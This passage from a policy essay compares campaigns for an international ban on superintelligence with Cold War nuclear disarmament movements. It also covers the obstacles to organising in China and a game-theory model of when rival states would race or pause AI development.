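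The organisers also deliberately left out the word "extinction". They said it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and that losing "meaningful human control" comes before most of the worst outcomes. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it also suggests that many of the elite supporters a treaty would need were unwilling to sign a statement naming PauseAI's main concern.

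The plan relied partly on two new UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence, and the organisers hoped it would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gathers governments and other interested parties, and the organisers wanted its July 2026 meeting in Geneva to produce a list. Under the plan, by the end of that year either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

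Neither body can stop a training run. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing any, and the dialogue is for discussion. A panel could still help a great deal by giving governments a shared account of the danger, as the climate panel has done. But emissions have kept rising despite decades of excellent climate reports. As of early December 2026, governments did not appear close to the agreement the signatories wanted.

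Days after the call, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The United States and China have agreed on one of the suggested red lines, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But they reached that understanding between themselves, and it requires them to give up very little.

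### What could middle powers withhold?

Middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan or Canada, which have wealth or influence but do not lead the AI race, could form a coalition without the great powers. The red lines organisers suggest beginning with a "coalition of the willing" drawn from countries in the G7's existing AI process. Alex Sobel's British bill and ControlAI's plans for the rest of the G7 would also push countries towards such a coalition.

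A coalition could declare superintelligence unacceptable and wait for the stigma to spread. Or it could withhold any of several things until the leaders complied, as the United States did with Argentina.

Europe's most obvious source of leverage is its market. The EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. Regulators can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can demand that it withdraw a dangerous model. The Act does not ban training more powerful models, but it shows that smaller states can regulate American companies without the US government's approval.

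Market access gives the coalition only limited leverage, though. A company that builds a superintelligent system for its own research would not be selling it in Europe until later, perhaps after the danger has arrived, so the coalition would have to punish the company by excluding its existing products. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the coalition's countries might accept losing that revenue if it expected superintelligence to multiply its total many times over. The coalition's own citizens and businesses would also lose tools they rely on, and voters could turn against the exclusion.

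Some middle powers are critical in a more direct way. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips and materials that frontier developers cannot easily replace. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, so a British ban would bind a leading laboratory, somewhat as Britain and France, which both produced landmines, bound themselves by giving them up. But Google could move the work to California, and many of the researchers would probably go with it. This leakage could leave Britain with less influence over frontier AI than before.

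The United States can also put pressure on these countries. Most of them rely on it for military protection, and Donald Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules burden American companies. A government that blocked AI products or supplies would have to expect retaliation. The boomerang works best when the outsiders are stronger than the government they are pressing, and here they are mostly weaker. Pressing China would be no easier, since many of these countries also depend on trade with it.

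### Should a ban begin without Washington and Beijing?

The best argument for going ahead without the great powers is that nobody has a veto. If negotiators wait for both rivals, either can delay a treaty indefinitely, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. A smaller group could settle definitions, draft inspection rules and find out which parts do not work. If a disaster then frightened the leading governments, they would have a text ready to sign. Even if smaller states never frightened an AI company, they could supply the technical framework that da Rui and Fournes want.

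A ban among smaller states might also help campaigners inside the rival countries. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that campaigners use international norms to strengthen a minority position at home. A senator who supports a ban sounds less eccentric if Britain, Canada and Japan already have one. This would help much more in the United States than in China, where campaigners have far less freedom to use such a norm. The result could be restraint by the United States alone, which many American voters fear.

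The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone is perhaps the most hopeful model. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive, and eventually every UN member joined. An AI treaty could copy this by reserving chips, investment or market access for members. But the United States, the largest producer of those chemicals, was among the protocol's main supporters from the start. The protocol shows how a coalition can draw in stragglers when a leading producer already belongs to it. A coalition formed against the wishes of both leading AI countries would not have that advantage.

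The simplest argument against such a ban is that most of its members would give up nothing. If fifty states with no frontier developers promise not to build superintelligence, the number of companies building it stays the same. Their governments could take credit for acting, and their voters might stop pressing for anything harder. The few members with something to lose would be the most likely to leave, as Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty.

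The landmine campaign took five years to win a treaty, and the nuclear campaign took ten. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, so an AI treaty would come in 2028 at the first pace or 2033 at the second. Stigma would then take more years to affect anyone outside the treaty. Many campaigners fear that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. On that timeline, a treaty that only shames the leaders in AI would probably come too late, even if campaigners won it as quickly as the landmine ban.

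A middle power such as Britain could support inspections, help draft a treaty and agree to close a dangerous project if the United States and China did the same, without driving Google DeepMind's researchers to California. Britain would keep its leverage, but it would also be waiting for the two governments that the coalition was supposed to bypass.

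## Nuclear disarmament campaigns on both sides of the Cold War

Opponents of nuclear weapons spent much of the Cold War trying to influence the American and Soviet governments at the same time. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York and Western Europe, and a handful in Moscow took far greater risks to say similar things. Both governments believed that falling behind could be fatal, which makes these campaigns the closest precedent for trying to influence rival countries developing frontier AI.

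### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that September. Within about eighteen months, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

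Fallout from nuclear tests gave people far from any test site a personal reason to object to the testing. Scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs in place of calcium, in milk and in children's teeth. American campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in Britain a year later. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. The campaigners wanted an end to all nuclear tests, and many hoped disarmament would follow.

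No independent campaign of this kind could operate in the Soviet Union, but Soviet scientists could reach their leaders, and from 1957 some of them met Western colleagues privately at the Pugwash conferences. According to *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023), Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access. In the United States, scientists had to compete with other groups for attention, and popular activism mattered more. In 1972 the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with the test ban and five other agreements, though he was assessing his own movement and probably overstated its influence.

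The United States and the Soviet Union first stopped nuclear testing without a treaty. Nikita Khrushchev announced a halt in the spring of 1958, and Dwight Eisenhower agreed to join five months later, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*. The joint halt lasted almost three years. France, which had made no commitment to stop, tested its first bomb during it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months set off the largest nuclear explosion in history.

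In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground, because they could not agree on how to check a wider ban. Other countries can collect debris from a bomb exploded in the air, but from a distance a small underground test looks much like an earthquake. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Americans wanted up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government refused. Khrushchev had earlier offered two or three a year.

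Nuclear testing continued underground for almost three decades after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,050 tests in that period. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty was still an achievement, since far less fallout reached the public. It is hard to say how much credit the campaigners deserve, because the missile crisis had also frightened both leaders, and both wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. But the governments did deal with fallout, which was the campaigners' main subject.

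In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer argues that arms control paradoxically helped protect the arms race from protesters. Once milk was safer, few parents had much reason to march against underground tests in Nevada. Governments had removed the harm that people noticed while continuing the tests that produced new weapons. Something similar could happen with AI if legislators dealt with fake images and dangerous chatbots but left the training of stronger models unregulated.

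### A freeze on both sides

By the late 1970s several American peace groups were asking their own government to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told a meeting of activists that they should ask both superpowers to stop together. Under her proposal, the nuclear freeze, both sides would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Their arsenals were roughly equal, so neither would fall behind. Da Rui and Fournes have made much the same choice for PauseAI by calling for a treaty and rejecting a unilateral pause.

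In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes a campaign that took care to be respectable. Its organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis, in the middle of the country. They planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the general public, and to enter elections only at the end. Supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted.

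The campaign then grew much faster than PauseAI has. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, about two thousand times the highest figure reported for a march against frontier AI. Campaigners collected 2.3 million signatures and delivered them to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, which won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent, slightly more than the Sanders–Casar AI bill received in its most favourable poll.

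None of this produced a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican Senate defeated a similar one. In 1984 the Democrats made the freeze part of their platform and lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan in a landslide. A campaign for an AI pause could therefore match the Freeze's support in polls, turnout at protests and backing from one of the two main parties, and still not win a pause.

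### How the protests reached Reagan

Reagan's officials took the Freeze more seriously than its defeat suggests. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, ran a group drawn from the CIA, the military and the State Department to argue against it. He told Wittner (*Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*) that he had ordered its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

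In April 1982 Reagan also began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He told the protesters, "I'm with you". The conservative activist Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. Dolan was exaggerating, and Reagan gave up little by making reassuring statements. Some of the changes that followed were harder to dismiss as rhetoric.

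Congress controlled the money for new weapons. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles, which were large, accurate and able to reach the Soviet Union from American soil, but it got funding for only fifty. Senators wanted to see a serious effort at arms control before they voted for even those. McFarlane recalled that the administration needed political support to get appropriations, and that this support required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". So although the movement could not get its own resolution through the Senate, it could still make it politically harder for the president to get the weapons he most wanted.

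Protesters could also influence nuclear policy through Western Europe. NATO planned to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles there from late 1983, in answer to the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at the region. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* recounts that the writer E. P. Thompson and others launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament (END), which opposed the missiles of both sides. Huge demonstrations followed. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, noticed that as the demonstrations grew, more allied defence ministers urged him to do more to get an agreement. The Dutch government put off its decision on the missiles until 1985 because it did not think parliament would approve them.

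These allies could press Washington because it needed their territory for its Pershing missiles, which had to be based in Europe to be useful. That dependence made this version of the boomerang pattern work better than most middle powers could expect it to over AI.

The protests also indirectly shaped the American negotiating position. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its medium-range missiles and NATO would deploy none. That night an American official, Richard Burt, joked to Mary Kaldor of END that "we got the idea from your banners". Some officials later said the administration made the offer because it expected a refusal. The Soviet Union would have been giving up deployed weapons in return for weapons the Americans had not yet built. Weinberger still worried that the Soviets might accept.

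The Soviet Union did reject the zero option, which seemed to have served its purpose. Reagan dropped it in March 1983 in favour of equal numbers on both sides. END lost on its most urgent demand that autumn, when the first new missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany despite some of the largest protests in European history.

Four years later the Soviet government offered to accept something very close to the zero option. George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought it would be "political dynamite" for the Americans to back out of an idea they had defended in public for so long. Margaret Thatcher had gone along with the zero option only because she hoped the Soviets would never accept it, and now she had to stand by it too. A promise made to quiet a protest had become binding once the rival accepted it. This is encouraging for Stop the AI Race, since its conditional pause is just as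 easy to promise, but it took a very unusual rival to hold the West to the zero option.

### How the protests reached Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted agreements with the West. Some of the people around him knew the Western campaigners well. One was the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had been meeting American scientists for years. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) recalls that in 1983 and 1984 he and his colleagues did not know that Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers.

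Doctors had a similar connection through International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). A small group of American and Soviet physicians founded it in 1980 because they believed both peoples had the same interest in survival, according to IPPNW's *A brief history*. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown led it with Evgeny Chazov, who had treated several Soviet leaders and could get the campaigners a hearing in the Kremlin more easily than any American march could.

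Some of the advice that reached Moscow concerned American politics. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, head of the Federation of American Scientists, met Soviet colleagues there to discuss Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a space-based missile defence plan that many American scientists refused to work on. The Soviet government was demanding limits on the plan before it would agree to cut missiles. Stone advised starting with the cuts, arguing that if both sides began reducing their missiles, Americans would lose interest in an expensive defence against them. Evangelista includes this among attempts to influence the other side's public and legislature. His argument gave Soviet leaders a reason to make a concession that looked foolish in purely military terms.

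Gorbachev's first big step was to stop nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. *The End of the Cold War* (Abrams, 2001), a review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, credits the decision at least partly to the transnational groups. Herbert Abrams co-founded IPPNW, so he was hardly neutral, but Evangelista had examined the rival explanations in detail.

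When the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in 1958, the United States joined within months. But it kept testing during the halt that Gorbachev began in 1985, even though he extended the halt through 1986 and allowed a private American group to measure tremors near the Soviet test site. In July 1986 about 120 people attended a scientists' forum in Moscow. According to *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union* (Fawcett, Forer and colleagues, 1986), the forum was meant to help Soviet officials decide what to do if the United States kept refusing to stop. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a year-and-a-half pause that campaigners had helped to persuade it to make.

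The evidence for their influence is better for the missiles. At a Politburo meeting that same month, Gorbachev proposed negotiating over medium-range missiles without first settling the dispute over missile defence. According to notes taken by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, he told his colleagues, "This will be our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He said this in private, to people he had no need to flatter about the peace movement, so it is stronger evidence than his public tributes. It shows that he wanted to impress foreign opinion, but not that he would have kept the missiles otherwise.

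Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846.

### Was it the protests?

George H. W. Bush gave the best-known alternative account in 1992, when he said "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and credited the success to "peace through strength". His account has some merit. NATO had missiles to trade away in 1987 only because the European protesters had failed to stop them in 1983. If END had won in the West, where it could march freely, Soviet leaders would have had less reason to remove the SS-20s, which END also opposed.

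But the timing does not fit Bush's account well. American military spending had been rising for several years before 1985, and Soviet leaders responded to the new missiles in Europe by walking out of the talks. They became willing to make large concessions after a change of leader. Gorbachev and other former Soviet officials have denied that American strength intimidated them, though they would probably have denied it even if it were true.

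Soviet economic trouble explains more. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev's domestic reforms required cheaper military policies and stable relations with the West. He also thought Gorbachev could change course because the army had lost much of its political power. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) likewise stress Soviet economic decline. But the economy also struggled under Leonid Brezhnev, who kept building SS-20s. A lack of money also doesn't explain why Gorbachev gave up so many missiles that his country had already paid for, or why he stopped nuclear testing before the United States did.

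Other historians emphasise the roles of Reagan and Gorbachev. Melvyn Leffler thinks that Reagan's empathy and willingness to learn mattered more than his military buildup, and describes him as Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner". Reagan did dislike nuclear weapons, as even Wittner accepts. Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, points out that both leaders wanted to abolish them without belonging to any movement, and argues that leaders and activists together moved policy from limiting arsenals to reducing them.

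These explanations can all be true. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a motive, and his contacts with Western scientists gave him ideas about which offers might work. Protest made Reagan's government readier to negotiate and much less able to refuse a good offer. Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the movement, goes further and claims that the Freeze and its allies left the presidents little choice. His interviews are good evidence that the movement changed how American officials talked and what they proposed. They are weaker evidence that it produced the treaty, which also depended on Gorbachev's rise to power, and no American campaign had brought that about. Without Gorbachev, Reagan might well have spent his second term making conciliatory speeches with no receptive Soviet leader to negotiate with.

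### Protest under Soviet rule

END had hoped that people in the East would organise against their own governments' weapons. In June 1982 eleven people in Moscow tried to do this, forming the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, usually known as the Moscow Trust Group. Their ideas were mild. They wanted ordinary Soviet and American citizens to meet, exchange proposals and take part in the dialogue on disarmament, and they blamed neither government more than the other.

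The Soviet government already had an official peace committee, which organised large demonstrations against NATO's missiles. It treated independent peace activity as a threat, however moderate. Police cut the group members' telephone lines and confined some of them to their flats. That August the authorities put the group's best-known founder, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital for about a month, and he left the country the following year. Courts sent other supporters to labour camps or internal exile. The group survived for several years and Western activists publicised its treatment, but there is no sign that the group changed Soviet nuclear policy.

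Seven years later another independent movement shut down much of the Soviet testing programme. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was standing for the new Soviet parliament, used his television time to read an appeal about the leaks instead of his campaign speech. Two days later thousands of people came to a meeting in Alma-Ata. They named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the main American and Soviet test sites, and called for both to close.

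*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) reports that the movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk took place in October 1989. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, formally closed the site in August 1991 and acknowledged the protesters' part in the decision.

Suleimenov had several advantages that Batovrin had lacked. Gorbachev had loosened censorship and allowed contested elections, so a critic could speak on television without going to prison. Suleimenov also headed Kazakhstan's official writers' union, which made him much harder to dismiss as a dissident. Batovrin's group had asked for trust between the superpowers, whereas Kazakhs could point to illness in particular villages and blame Moscow for it. Local officials, who were gaining power of their own, had good reasons to take the campaigners'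 side.

The Soviet state was also becoming much weaker. Nazarbayev closed the site about a week after a failed coup had ruined what was left of Moscow's authority. The campaign succeeded partly because the government could no longer enforce its decisions, so a similar campaign might not succeed against a government that can.

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that after 1989 transnational disarmament campaigners faced fewer constraints but were less successful at getting their policies carried out. Under the old system, a scientist had only needed to persuade the general secretary. Once power was spread among parliaments, republics and ministries, persuading one leader achieved much less. The scientists had done best when the state was closed to pressure from below and its leader was friendly, whereas the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement needed the state to open up.

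The Soviet government could move its tests elsewhere, and it carried out one last test in the Arctic in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced another halt. This time the Americans followed, after Congress voted for a moratorium in 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States had much less to fear from stopping.

### Harrison's estimates

Charlie Harrison estimated how likely each outcome was with the protests and how likely it would have been without them, and reported the difference in percentage points.

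| Outcome | How much protest raised its chance |
|---|---|
| Reagan's shift towards a freeze in the 1980s | 20 to 40 points |
| The American–Soviet treaties that followed | 5 to 15 points |
| Kazakhstan gives up the nuclear weapons it inherited | 5 to 15 points |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 points |

The estimates in the first two rows are reasonably consistent. If the treaties were impossible without Reagan's shift, and protest affected them only by making that shift more likely, then the effect on the treaties equals the effect on Reagan multiplied by the chance of a treaty once he had changed. Dividing the treaty figures (5 and 15) by the Reagan figures (20 and 40) gives a chance of roughly 25 to 38 per cent. That seems fair as a forecast from 1983, when Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union and few people in the West had heard of Gorbachev. If the protests also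 influenced Gorbachev, as Wittner believes, Harrison's estimate for the treaties may be too low.

The estimates in both rows are Harrison's informed guesses, and their agreement doesn't make either row accurate. He spent about two to four hours reading about each case and says he may have missed important factors. He also discloses that he has taken part in several AI protests.

The last two rows concern countries that were deciding whether to acquire or keep nuclear weapons and had strong reasons not to. Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and building one would have split their governing party. American money and diplomacy helped persuade Kazakhstan to give up its weapons. These cases are weak evidence of how much protesters can influence a superpower that wants its weapons.

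Still, the drop from 20–40 points to 5–15 is plausible and useful. Campaigners can change what a president says, and perhaps what he offers, more easily than they can produce an agreement that needs two governments. Even the lower figure would justify a great deal of effort for someone who thinks humanity's fate depends on the treaty.

### Why these movements rise and fade

Nuclear weapons have threatened everyone continuously since the 1950s, yet most people have protested against them only in short bursts. Meyer thinks that movements grow when experts and politicians disagree among themselves, and that the size of the danger and clever tactics explain little of the pattern. The losing side in such a dispute keeps the argument private as long as it expects a fair hearing next time, but turns to the public for help if it is shut out. When Reagan filled his administration with critics of arms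 control, many respected specialists suddenly had no one in government to talk to, and the Freeze gained expert allies.

Campaigns fade when the government appears to have the problem under control, even if it hasn't solved it. Reagan's gentler speeches and the return of negotiations made the Freeze seem less urgent, even while military spending rose and the new missiles arrived in Europe. Wittner adds that newspapers and television lost interest after 1983. In 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, the Freeze merged with the old test-ban committee. The merged organisation still exists but has never held another rally the size of the one in Central Park.

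Meyer's account fits the recent history of AI campaigns fairly well. Jacob Coxon warned the public after working inside two of the leading companies, and PauseAI's sign-ups jumped. The White House accord of September 2026 might weaken the AI campaigns as arms talks weakened the Freeze, by reassuring worried voters with a signing ceremony. Volunteers were still marching in November, so it is too early to tell.

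Meyer advises organisations to survive the quiet years, form broad coalitions and learn to claim modest gains as victories. The last part is difficult for PauseAI. A peace campaigner could count fifty missiles instead of two hundred as a victory, because each missile left unbuilt made the arsenal a little smaller. But if PauseAI's leaders are right about superintelligence, a rule that stopped three out of four companies from building it would hardly help.

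### Fewer warheads, but no halt to development

Wittner overstates the Freeze's success when he writes that it had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s because the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. The number of warheads in the world did fall by about four-fifths from more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s, which greatly reduced the damage a war could do. But throughout the 1980s both sides went on designing and deploying new missiles, which a freeze in 1980 would have prevented. They stopped testing only after some 1,700 explosions between them, and their laboratories then turned to computer simulations to maintain and study the weapons.

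The Freeze would have allowed laboratory research but stopped testing, production and deployment, which an opponent had some hope of seeing. PauseAI's proposal is almost the reverse, because it would stop development and leave existing systems in use. The closest nuclear equivalent to a ban on large training runs is a ban on all testing, which campaigners won only in part in 1963.

The campaigns had one partial success, against missile defences, which neither side had yet built in large numbers. In the 1960s scientists on both sides came to believe that these defences would make the arms race worse, because each government would build more missiles to get through them. American campaigners opposed the defences at home while Pugwash scientists discussed them with Soviet colleagues. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited the defences but allowed research, and the United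 States withdrew from it thirty years later. Missile defence was also a good candidate for restraint, since it was expensive and nobody was sure it would work.

The hydrogen bomb was more like superintelligence, because its power was unknown and a rival might get it first. In October 1949 the American government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against building it. Some hoped that the Soviet Union would agree not to build one either. The debate was secret, so no citizens' movement could take part. Three months later President Truman decided to go ahead, and one of the resulting bombs dusted the *Lucky Dragon* with ash.

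## What happens when only one rival is under pressure: the United States and China

The campaigners who rallied on 14 November 2026 wanted a treaty between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They could march in San Francisco, Paris and Berlin, but in Beijing the police would almost certainly have stopped them. Critics of the movement think this imbalance is fatal. Their objection has three steps:

1. Protest can slow frontier AI in the United States but not in China.
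2. If only the United States slows down, China catches up or takes the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the present race.

If all three are true, a pause movement does harm even if its members are right about the danger. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a remark quoted by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

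Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody should care about the first two steps, because a pause in one country would add little safety if the other carried on. She may not care about the third, since it would hardly matter which country's system killed everyone.

### What people can organise in China

To open an office in Shanghai, PauseAI would have to register with the police and find an approved Chinese organisation to sponsor it, as a law in force since January 2017 requires of any foreign nonprofit that wants an office in mainland China. A group without an office can run temporary activities, but only with a Chinese partner and after notifying the authorities. The law also forbids foreign groups to engage in or fund political activities, and nobody in China may take money from an unregistered one. PauseAI therefore could not give volunteers in China the small grants it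 gives volunteers elsewhere.

Chinese citizens would also find it hard to start their own group. They need police permission to demonstrate and rarely get it. In 2015 police detained five women for more than a month because they planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. The government disapproves of sexual harassment, so it was presumably the organising that alarmed the police.

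Online censorship has followed a similar logic. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services and checked which later disappeared. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they report that censors often left harsh criticism of officials alone but were much more likely to delete posts about events that might bring people together, even if the posts supported the government. The data come from 2011, before Xi took power, and censors have since become stricter about criticism too. Still, the finding suggests that a Chinese blogger could write about the dangers of AI more safely than she could invite her readers to a march.

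People in China still complain a good deal, and they can petition government offices, call a city hotline or sue. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned the authorities to limit driverless cars, which it said were taking its drivers' work. Citizens have also won some local protests. In 2007 thousands of people in Xiamen opposed a chemical plant by going for what they called a stroll. In a clear case of leakage, the authorities moved the plant to a nearby city, where it caught fire after an explosion in 2015.

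National policy is harder for protesters to influence, but not impossible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict COVID-19 controls, some of them holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, though it had other reasons to, since the virus was spreading anyway and the economy was suffering. Police later detained some of the protesters. The protesters had also spent months locked in their homes, and few people in China have a comparable grievance about the training of AI models.

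Chinese scientists have more freedom to speak out. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had created gene-edited babies, more than a hundred of them condemned him in an open letter, and a court later sent him to prison. Criticising an industry that the government is promoting would be riskier than criticising one man who had broken the rules, but the case suggests that scientists can call for restraint if officials don't see them as opponents.

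### What Chinese people, scientists and officials think

Chinese people appear to like AI more than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But Ipsos questions people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole.

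In April 2023 the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research group, ran a smaller online survey about pausing AI development, in response to the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Of about 500 respondents, more than 90 per cent wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model, but only about a quarter supported a pause of more than six months. The sample was not representative, and the survey took place before most people had used a strong chatbot.

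Fear may also distort the answers. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), compared direct questions with a method that hid each person's answer. Expressed support for the government was about 25 percentage points higher when the question was direct. People probably feel freer to talk about chatbots than about the Communist Party, but some may still overstate their enthusiasm for AI because the government champions it. The surveys give little reason to expect a large Chinese pause movement, even if the law allowed one.

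Several prominent Chinese scientists share the campaigners' worries. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western scientists in a statement from Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise that June. If China has a counterpart to Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who advised Gorbachev, it is probably someone like Yao.

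Chinese officials also talk about losing control of AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and that autumn it also proposed that AI should always remain under human control. In a 2024 safety framework, a Chinese standards committee listed loss of human control among the dangers of AI.

None of this has stopped Chinese companies from trying to catch up. Shortly after the 2025 statement on superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. But this is one company's plan rather than a national programme, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, the second step of the objection needs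 more care, because some of China's haste may be a response to America's.

### The race as a game

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a state would pause out of self-interest. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once whether to race or pause, and four quantities determine what it should do:

- The **capability gap** (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead. It is zero if the two are level.
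- The **winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **Uncertainty** (σ) concerns whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. The more uncertainty there is, the less a lead counts.
- The **cost of losing control** (C) is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If C is 4, a disaster is four times as bad as a safe victory is good.

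A state that pauses runs no risk of causing a disaster. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. But racing gives a state a boost equal to a lead of 0.15.

The 15 per cent figure is a judgement loosely based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Many experts therefore think the danger is real, but the survey does not measure how much of it a pause would remove.

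Suppose that the two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racer has a 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 per cent, chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because a safe defeat is worth nothing. When C is 4, this is about 0.20. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation for three values of C.

| Situation | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
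|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption.

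When C is 4, the result is the Trust outcome, in which each state does best by copying the other. Pausing gives 0.50 and racing only 0.20 if the rival pauses, but racing is the less bad choice if the rival races. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

When C is 10, each state should pause even if the other races, and the result is Safe Harmony. In this example, a state starts to copy its rival when C passes about 1.6, and once C passes about 8.9, it pauses whatever its rival does.

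The fourth outcome, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, slightly more than the boost from racing, and C is 2. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway, so it prefers to be careful and pauses. The laggard would win only 12 per cent of the time if both paused, but racing raises its chance to 38 per cent, so it races. Critics of the pause movement fear something close to this, with the United States as the careful frontrunner.

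A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7 while the states are level, the threshold for copying a pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect.

### Raising the cost in one country only

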